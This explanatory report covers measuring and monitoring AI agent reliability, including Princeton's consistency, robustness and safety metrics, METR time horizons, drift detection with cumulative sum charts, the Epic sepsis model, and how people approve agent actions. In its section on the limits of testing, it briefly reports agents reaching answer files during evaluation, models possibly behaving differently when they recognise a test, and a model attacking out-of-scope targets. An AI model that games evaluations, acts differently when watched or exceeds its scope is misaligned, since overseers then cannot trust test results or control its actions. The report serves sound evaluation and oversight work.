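*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs with two kinds of stress, each at several levels. One changes the wording or details of the task, and the other makes the agent's tools fail. Making tools fail is an idea from chaos engineering, in which software engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. The retailer could do the same by cutting off the order database halfway through a trial chat.

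### Twelve measurements at Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate these properties from plain accuracy. They looked at how engineers treat reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and industrial processes, and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

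| Dimension | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, then the average; p̂ is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in their mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of the longer |
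| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and calls, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Changed environment | The same ratio, with renamed fields and new data formats |
| Robustness | Reworded requests | The same ratio, with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
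| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity weight in tasks where it broke one |

The outcome formula gives a task 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also gives 1 if all five fail, because the group wants to measure consistency separately from success. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and the project's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction.

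The three predictability metrics overlap, but an agent can do well on one and badly on another. An agent that succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff tell which answers are wrong. Its Brier score is 0.79. If it instead reported 95 per cent confidence in its correct answers and 30 per cent in its wrong ones, its Brier score would be 0.97, and staff could use its confidence to decide which cases to check.

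Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. They report safety separately.

The 15 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, date from March 2024 to May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known grading errors, and at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Where a model had a randomness setting, the group turned it to zero, so any remaining variation came from other sources, such as hardware rounding and server load.

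The group then repeated the tasks under stress. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. Each tool call had a 20 per cent chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error. In a third set of runs, the tools returned the same information but used different field names and a new format for dates and times. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

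### What the Princeton group found

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, solved 20.5 per cent of the airline tasks and had an overall reliability of 0.70, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3 per cent and 0.81 for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. GPT-5.5, released four months later, reached 79.5 per cent and 0.89, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

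Progress was slower on GAIA's open-ended questions. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 24 percentage points more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier, but reliability rose by only 0.04. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, a tenth lower than on τ-bench.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
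|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
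| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Consistency improved least. GPT-5.5 solved more GAIA tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less consistent. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. All 15 agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the sequence. A change in sequence may not matter if the refund agent only switches between looking up the customer's order first and looking up the policy first, but it matters a great deal if the agent sometimes pays before checking the customer's identity.

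In the robustness tests, the agents handled broken tools well but reworded requests badly. Averaged over both sets of tasks, 12 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more under tool faults, while scores for reworded requests ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording had a larger effect on GAIA, where scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few bookings and tools to choose from, but a research agent may start an entirely different search.

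The high scores under faults deserve some caution. In the group's published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, and the chance of recovery rises with each attempt. These figures imply that the agent has to deal with a fault in only about 2 per cent of all calls. An hour-long outage of a shop's database would be a harder test for its agent.

Predictability improved most, and on the airline tasks it accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of it. An agent that claims 95 per cent confidence in everything scores 0.28 if it gets 20 per cent of tasks right and 0.82 if it gets 80 per cent right, even though its confidence never distinguishes its successes from its failures. Discrimination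 is the better guide here. On the airline tasks it rose from 0.41, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.72, so GPT-5.5's confidence gives some indication of which tasks it got wrong. On GAIA, the group found no clear improvement in discrimination and a decline in some of the newest models.

Safety improved a great deal and then levelled off. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64 per cent of airline tasks, GPT-5.2 in 5 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 6 per cent. With only 26 tasks, the difference between the last two is not meaningful. At 80 per cent accuracy, choosing 26 tasks at random also gives a standard error of about 8 points, so the table can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than GPT-5.5 at airline work. An agent that broke no rule in 26 tasks might still break a rule in 10 per cent of cases.

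The group acknowledges that its two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. It also ran each set with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might change the results. Setting the randomness to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The choice of metrics and weights is also partly subjective, because consistency is not desirable in every use. For example, a company that wants an agent to suggest product names would not want the same ten names every time.

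The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April and May 2026. According to Princeton, every recent model it added was noticeably more accurate than its predecessor, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra or its successors, and it is an open question whether reliability still lags behind accuracy.

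### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so engineers can find and repair the problems, while the other fails on different tasks in every run. The argument for concentrating on accuracy is that reliability will follow, since an agent that solves every task every time is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests as the models improve.

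The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because even accuracy well below 100 per cent limits how inconsistent a system can be. The lowest possible long-run score for outcome consistency is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Some of the apparent progress in predictability also comes from accuracy alone, as the Brier example shows. If models become nearly perfect at customer service, most of the twelve scores will rise without special effort.

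An agent that got 99 per cent of refunds right and sent the rest to the wrong accounts would make ten times as many of these errors as the retailer allows. Greater accuracy helps only if it removes the failures that matter, so the retailer has to test for those directly. There is therefore still a practical reason to use separate criteria, even if a single reliability score turns out to add less information beyond accuracy than its creators hoped.

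### Longer tasks

Most tasks in existing tests, such as issuing a refund, take minutes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also includes much longer ones. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks an agent completes. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons refer to human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner or later.

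The two horizons can be far apart. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it put the 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes. Both have risen quickly since. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours in May. For the 80 per cent horizon, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

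METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it described its results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. "At least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limit of the test as much as the model's ability. Even a reliable 80 per cent horizon would be of limited use to the retailer, which tolerates errors in only 4 per cent of chats. To show 99 per cent success at a given length, a model would have to complete 299 tasks of that length without a failure, and tasks that take a skilled person two days are expensive to write and to time.

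People often explain the difficulty of long tasks by compounding errors. If an agent gets each step right with probability q and must get all n steps right, it succeeds with probability q^n. At 99 per cent per step, it completes a ten-step task 90 per cent of the time but a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the hundred-step task 90 per cent of the time. The same formula explains how the retailer's agent could be wrong in only 0.4 per cent of messages but about 4 per cent of chats.

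If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, as the formula assumes, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27, probably because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. An agent fails at some short tasks nearly every time and completes some that take a person all day, so its success rate falls more gradually with task length than the formula implies.

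Compounding the error rate of each step overstates the risk of failure when an agent can notice and fix its mistakes. A coding agent that runs its program, sees it crash and repairs the faulty line can still complete the task. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, an error rate of 1 per cent per step falls to an effective rate of 0.1 per cent. But some errors can't be fixed: the refund agent can repeat a search of the order database, but it can't take back money that has reached a stranger's card.

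The formula can also overestimate reliability, because errors may become more frequent as a task goes on. An agent that misreads an order number at the start may rely on it in every later step. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after the system became erratic in long sessions. They list the growth of errors over time as an open research question, along with how to tell whether an agent's notes and files still match reality several hours into a job. Until researchers answer these questions, a team whose agent will work for eight hours has to test it over the full period.

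### What testing cannot show

A run of 2,995 refunds without a failure supports a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 only for refunds like those in the test. The retailer's first test used chats from when the returns window was 60 days, so even a hundred times as many would not have revealed a problem with the 30-day rule. Rabanser and colleagues don't present their scores as probabilities of failure in service, because an agent's tasks don't come from a fixed distribution that can be sampled fairly. They recommend automatically varying the names, formats and faults in tests, and repeating the tests at intervals after release.

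Random trials are especially poor at finding failures that a determined attacker would find. Suppose one odd phrase in a million makes the agent change the account for a refund. The team would probably not come across it in 3,000 trials, or even 30,000. A fraudster who discovers it can use it in every chat and tell others, so the failure rate in service will depend on how many people know the phrase. The Princeton study deliberately leaves out such attacks. The retailer needs a separate test in which people try to trick the agent, though it will cover only the tricks they think of.

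A model may also recognise that it is in a test. When Princeton audited its GAIA runs, it found that the paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name. Agents could also reach a file that held the correct answers, and they often went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The group closed these loopholes before publishing its final results. The agents may only have been looking for the quickest route to an answer, but the same clues would let a model behave more carefully in a test than in service. GPT-6 Astra may have been less careful in a test than it would be in service when it made simulated attacks on out-of-scope targets.

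The retailer can make simulated customers harder for the agent to recognize by basing its trials on real chats, with plausible order numbers and customers who wander off the subject, but it can't rule out that the agent will still recognize them. If the agent treats simulated customers differently, the 2,995 clean refunds are evidence only about how it treats simulated customers, and another 30,000 from the same kind of trial would not change that.

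## Monitoring performance after release

Once the agent serves real customers, the team no longer has to guess what they will ask, but it also doesn't know the right response to each chat in advance, as it did in the tests it scripted. A person or a program has to work out afterwards whether the agent was right, and most chats go unchecked.

### What the retailer records

The retailer keeps the customer's messages, the agent's replies and tool calls, the outcome and any complaint. The tool call records include details such as the amount of a refund and the account it went to. The retailer also logs which versions of the model, the instructions and the policy document were in use. Without these version records, staff who find a jump in errors can't tell which change came just before it.

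Staff grade a random sample of 200 chats a day, or 1 per cent of the total, which takes ten hours at three minutes a chat. A single day's sample gives only a rough estimate. If the agent is wrong in 4 per cent of chats, the sample will contain between 3 and 13 wrong ones (1.5 to 6.5 per cent) on about 19 days in 20. Over 30 days, staff grade 6,000 chats, and the margin of error shrinks to about half a percentage point either way.

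A small random sample will seldom include a rare failure. If two refunds a day go to the wrong account, a 1 per cent sample will include one of them about every 50 days. The retailer therefore runs the same program that checked account numbers in testing on every refund. Staff could also grade a larger share of refund chats than of other chats, as long as they weight each group's results by its share of all chats when they calculate the overall error rate.

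Complaints can reveal problems in chats that nobody grades, but the customers who complain aren't typical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at NIST workshops said the same of pop-up surveys, which people tend to ignore unless they are unhappy. Complaints also tend to miss errors in the customer's favor. A customer who receives a refund that policy forbids has no reason to write in, so the 200 mistaken refunds a day after the returns window changed would have produced almost no complaints.

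### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Rao and colleagues quote earlier research that describes correct answers in live monitoring as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If the agent promises delivery by Friday, nobody can be sure before Friday that the promise was good. If it sends a refund to the wrong account and the program doesn't detect the error, the customer may wait a week before asking where the money is. If it refuses a valid refund and the customer gives up, the retailer may never find out.

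A fault does more damage when evidence of it arrives late. If a fault causes the agent to get 400 more chats wrong each day and the evidence takes a week to arrive, it will get another 2,800 wrong before the monitoring figures start to change. Graders can shorten the wait by checking the order and the policy themselves, but each chat then takes longer to grade.

### Grading by another model

A second language model could grade all 20,000 chats every day. Developers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that these graders come close to human quality on many open-ended tasks. However, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 74 per cent still depended mainly on human evaluation, with model graders as a supplement. Many of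 the respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, so the figure may not hold for the whole industry.

A model grader that receives only the text of a chat can't check whether the parcel really was due on Friday. The November survey therefore favours graders that can gather evidence before giving a verdict, for example by looking up the order. An earlier survey from January, also titled *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), warns that a model grading many qualities at once gives coarse scores. A grader can also make the same mistakes as the agent, for example when both use the same outdated policy document.

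The retailer has to test the grader against human judgment, but simple agreement is a poor measure. When 4 per cent of chats are wrong, a grader that passes every chat matches human judgment 96 per cent of the time. The retailer needs both the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound chats that the grader flags, and the miss rate, which is the share of wrong chats that it passes.

Suppose the false alarm rate is 3 per cent and the miss rate 20 per cent. If the agent is wrong in 4 per cent of chats, the grader flags 6.1 per cent of them. Staff can recover the true rate with the formula

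true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate),

which here gives (0.0608 − 0.03) ÷ 0.77 = 0.04. Even this mediocre grader would be good at detecting change. If the agent's error rate rose to 6 per cent, the grader would flag about 310 more chats a day, while chance typically moves the daily count by only about 35. The rise would be obvious on the first day.

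Measuring the miss rate takes more work, because a random sample of 200 chats contains only about eight wrong ones. Staff can build a larger set of wrong chats from past incidents, although mistakes people have already noticed may be easier to catch than the rest. They should also keep a fixed set of human-graded chats and run the grader on it regularly. If an update raised the grader's false alarm rate from 3 to 5 per cent, the grader would flag about 380 more chats a day, and the agent would seem to have got worse when it hadn't changed.

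### Why performance drifts

The agent's overall error rate can rise when the mix of requests changes, even if the agent gets no worse at any kind of request. Suppose it gets 10 per cent of gift returns wrong and 3 per cent of everything else. When gift returns make up 5 per cent of chats, its overall error rate is 3.35 per cent. In January they rise to 25 per cent of chats, and the error rate rises to 4.75 per cent, which is over the limit. Staff can anticipate this by tracking the mix of requests, without grading any chats.

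The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, which statisticians call concept drift. After the retailer shortened its returns window, customers kept sending the same messages, but "yes" became the wrong reply to a return request on day 45. Tracking the inputs would show nothing unusual, so staff can find the problem only by grading chats against the new policy or by knowing that the policy has changed.

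Tools change too. If a delivery company starts writing dates with the month first, the agent may tell a customer that a parcel due on 5 March will arrive on 3 May. There would be nothing wrong with the model or the policy document, and staff would find the cause only in the records of tool calls.

Finally, the supplier may update the model, possibly without telling the retailer. A newer model isn't necessarily better for a particular job. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions and tests so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer one can break the agent, so some keep the old model running alongside the new one. The retailer can ask its supplier for a model version that won't change. It can also run the same few hundred test chats every night, with recorded tool responses and an unchanged policy document. A clear fall in the score would suggest that the model has changed,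 because everything else in the test stays the same.

### The cumulative sum chart

The retailer needs a rule that tells staff when a rise in errors is more than chance. Suppose the agent is running at its limit of 4 per cent, so a day's sample of 200 contains eight wrong chats on average. If staff find 12, the rate may have risen to 6 per cent, but an agent still at 4 per cent will produce 12 or more on about one day in nine. The cumulative sum chart, which statisticians developed in the 1950s to monitor factory production, solves this by adding up the evidence from successive days. Each day, staff calculate

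S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

where x_t is the number of wrong chats in that day's sample and S starts at zero. The constant k is a daily allowance. Staff usually set it halfway between the average they can accept and the one they want to detect, which here means halfway between 8 and 12, so k = 10. A day with more than ten errors pushes S up, and a day with fewer brings it down, though never below zero. The chart gives an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h, which the retailer sets at 20.

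At 4 per cent, S tends to fall by two a day and stays near zero. At 6 per cent, it rises by two a day on average and takes about ten days to reach the threshold. One such run might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chats in the sample | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| S | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 21 |

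No single day's result is alarming, but S passes 20 on the tenth day. By then the agent has got about 4,000 more chats wrong than it would have at 4 per cent, because two extra percentage points come to 400 chats a day. A sudden failure triggers the alarm much sooner. If the agent got 20 per cent of chats wrong, the first day's sample would contain about 40 errors and S would jump to 30.

A lower h gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. The approximate averages, if each chat is independent of the others, are:

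| h | Delay after a rise from 4% to 6% | Extra wrong chats by the alarm | Time between false alarms at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 to 4 days | 1,400 | 2 months |
| 10 | 6 days | 2,400 | 20 months |
| 20 | 10 to 11 days | Just over 4,000 | More than a century |

On these figures, an h of 20 is too cautious for the retailer. Lowering it to 10 would prevent nearly 2,000 wrong chats each time the error rate rose like this, but would lead to one needless investigation every year or two. False alarms would be more frequent than in the table because real errors come in clusters, such as when the order database is down. Grading 400 chats a day, with k raised to 20 and h left at 20, would also cut the delay to about six days, but would take staff another ten hours a day.

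The chart would also have missed the errors that began when the returns window changed. The agent's error rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, or from four to six wrong chats in a sample of 200. Both are well below the allowance of ten, so S would have stayed near zero however long the mistake went on. The retailer needs a separate chart for refunds. About 10 per cent of refunds breached the policy after the change, so a daily sample of 100 refunds would have contained about ten bad ones. With k at 2 and h at 5, the chart would probably have raised an alarm on the first day.

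### What practitioners say they lack

The retailer in this example has one agent, a clear policy and staff who grade chats every day. Organisations with real systems often have less to work with. In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops, attended by more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting report, NIST AI 800-4 of March 2026, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The retailer's agent could need all six:

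| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of chats resolved wrongly |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure give consistent service? | Hours when the order database is down |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Customers who misunderstand a reply |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to redirect refunds |
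| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Chats in which the agent fails to say it is an AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Groups of customers who wrongly lose refunds more often |

Workshop participants mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality, but not how to measure it. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and whether anyone had established a baseline before release. Without a baseline and an agreed deviation from it, an organisation has no basis for choosing k and h. Some also said it was unclear what staff should do when monitoring detects an anomaly.

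Fragmented logs make failures harder to trace. The retailer's chats may be held by the model's supplier, its refunds in a payment system and its policy in a document store, each with its own clock and customer number. To find out why one refund went wrong, an analyst has to match records from all three. Multi-agent systems are harder still, because communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. Fuller logs also hold more personal data, and practitioners were worried about how to review them without invading customers' privacy.

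Incentives can discourage monitoring even when the tools exist. Workshop participants said customers may not pay for it as an extra feature, developers feel pressure to move fast, and companies have little reason to report incidents. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study. Monitoring is also easy to cut from a budget because it costs money now and its benefit is avoiding losses.

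Human factors produced the widest range of gaps and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers. Practitioners said they knew too little about who uses their systems, what those users intend, and how users' behaviour changes as they get used to the system. For example, if customers learn that the agent approves refunds for items they call faulty, more of them will call items faulty, and the agent's own decisions will cause its inputs to drift.

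NIST's report is a useful list of problems, but it doesn't measure how common or serious they are. The organisers worked from notes of what participants said, and the two smaller workshops were by invitation. The report also doesn't recommend particular methods, and a lack of trusted guidance was one of the participants' main complaints.

### A sepsis model that fell short

A well-documented gap between claimed and measured performance involves a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

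Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays in 2021, they found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all stays, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. In every 1,000 stays, there would be about 180 alerts, which would catch 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis.

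Hospitals had used the model for years without recognising this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that doctors receive alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge accuracy across a population. A doctor who gets seven false alarms in a row may suspect that the model performs poorly, but can't know how poorly without counting the cases it missed.

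Later studies confirmed the shortfall. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined results for 922,754 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also scored below the company's figures, but its model for detecting patients who are getting worse scored 0.79, close to Epic's reported 0.80. Drift probably didn't cause the sepsis shortfall. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one cause was using antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a high score after that comes too late to help.

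Epic released a second version in 2022, and the same study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version kept running in the background, which allowed a comparison on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, while the old version had 0.65 to 0.84. This is good evidence that the new version is better, at least where hospitals have adjusted it to their own past data, as all four health systems had. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

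The new version also needs local checks. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts. Even with the threshold set correctly for each site, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. At Michigan, the study left out 30 per cent of sepsis cases because they developed within the first hour, before the blood test that the model needs. If the model catches 60 per cent of the rest, it catches only about 42 per cent of all cases there.

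The hospitals also had no record of who had sepsis that was fully independent of the alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct whether or not the patient had sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small, but Wong and colleagues couldn't rule it out. The retailer would have the same problem if its graders could see the agent's verdict before giving their own.

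### How many organisations monitor

The clearest figures on monitoring also come from American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, but only 58 per cent did so for all or most of them. Eighteen per cent answered "don't know", even though the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology.

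These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals monitor their AI models. About half of the hospitals contacted responded, and they described their own practice. A hospital that checked its models once, a month after installation, could give the same answer as one that checks them every day. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also found that 58 per cent monitored their models, but it used the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

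The survey also covers only predictive models, such as those for sepsis. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of American hospitals were using generative AI by 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Its most common use was writing up notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis prediction with a diagnosis, but to find an error in a note, someone who was in the room has to read it or listen to the recording.

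## Deciding which cases go to a person

Monitoring finds most of the agent's mistakes after they have affected customers. To stop a bad refund before the money leaves, the retailer has to escalate it to a person. Approving all 2,000 refunds a day would take seven people, so the retailer needs a way to choose which ones to escalate. Companies use four main methods, often in combination.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails |
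|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | A description of the proposed action | Approve or refuse | People stop reading the requests |
| Fixed rules by type of action | Facts a program can check, such as the amount | Allow, ask or block | A harmful action belongs to a permitted type |
| A threshold on confidence | The system's estimate that it is right | Proceed or ask | The system is confident and wrong |
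| A second model screens actions | The user's request and the proposed action | Allow or block, with a person as backstop | The model misjudges what the user agreed to |

### When a person approves everything

Anthropic designed Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. Its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

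People can approve nearly every request and still be careful, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them. Anthropic suspects carelessness partly because users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a job, which shows they are willing to refuse. However, a plan gives people more to disagree about than a command that lists some files.

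Anthropic also ran an experiment with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers with their own files at stake, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing approval requests with an automated check, and outsiders haven't repeated the experiment.

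Reports from users suggest similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because it would otherwise have asked hundreds of times per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed choice. The retailer would make the same mistake if it asked staff to approve "$40 to customer 20418" without showing the order date or the name on the account.

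One remedy is to ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the plan before the agent starts. The user then makes one considered decision instead of dozens of quick ones, but the agent may still encounter something the plan didn't cover.

### Inattention or a change of style?

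Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with around 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

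Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, requiring approval for every action would slow people down without making them much safer.

The other interpretation is that people get tired of the requests. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Their repeated approval seems to have reflected habit or fatigue more than trust.

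The rise in interruptions fits Anthropic's interpretation, but it has other possible causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. It also found that users supplied missing context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who stop a stuck agent aren't necessarily watching for danger. New users also started on manual approval by default, so some may have just switched to the setting they preferred all along.

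Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and its figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. For requests about single actions, the experiment with paid testers makes inattention the more convincing explanation. It is less clear whether people who turn the requests off then watch closely enough, though probably only some do.

### Fixed rules

The retailer already has a fixed rule that sends every refund above $200 to a person. Staff can predict exactly what the rule will do, and testing it takes minutes. Such rules work best for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible, although it relied on Claude to classify them. At that rate, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would send a person 80 of every 10,000.

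However, an action's type is only a rough guide to its harm. A $40 refund to a stranger's account passes the $200 rule just as a correct one does. Rules also go out of date. Before its returns window changed, the retailer might have set a rule that sent refunds on purchases more than 60 days old to staff. After the change, that rule would have let through all 200 mistaken refunds a day.

People who write rules to avoid interruptions tend to make them too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that many of these rules covered any program in a common language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's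 staff did the same with Codex, the company's coding agent.

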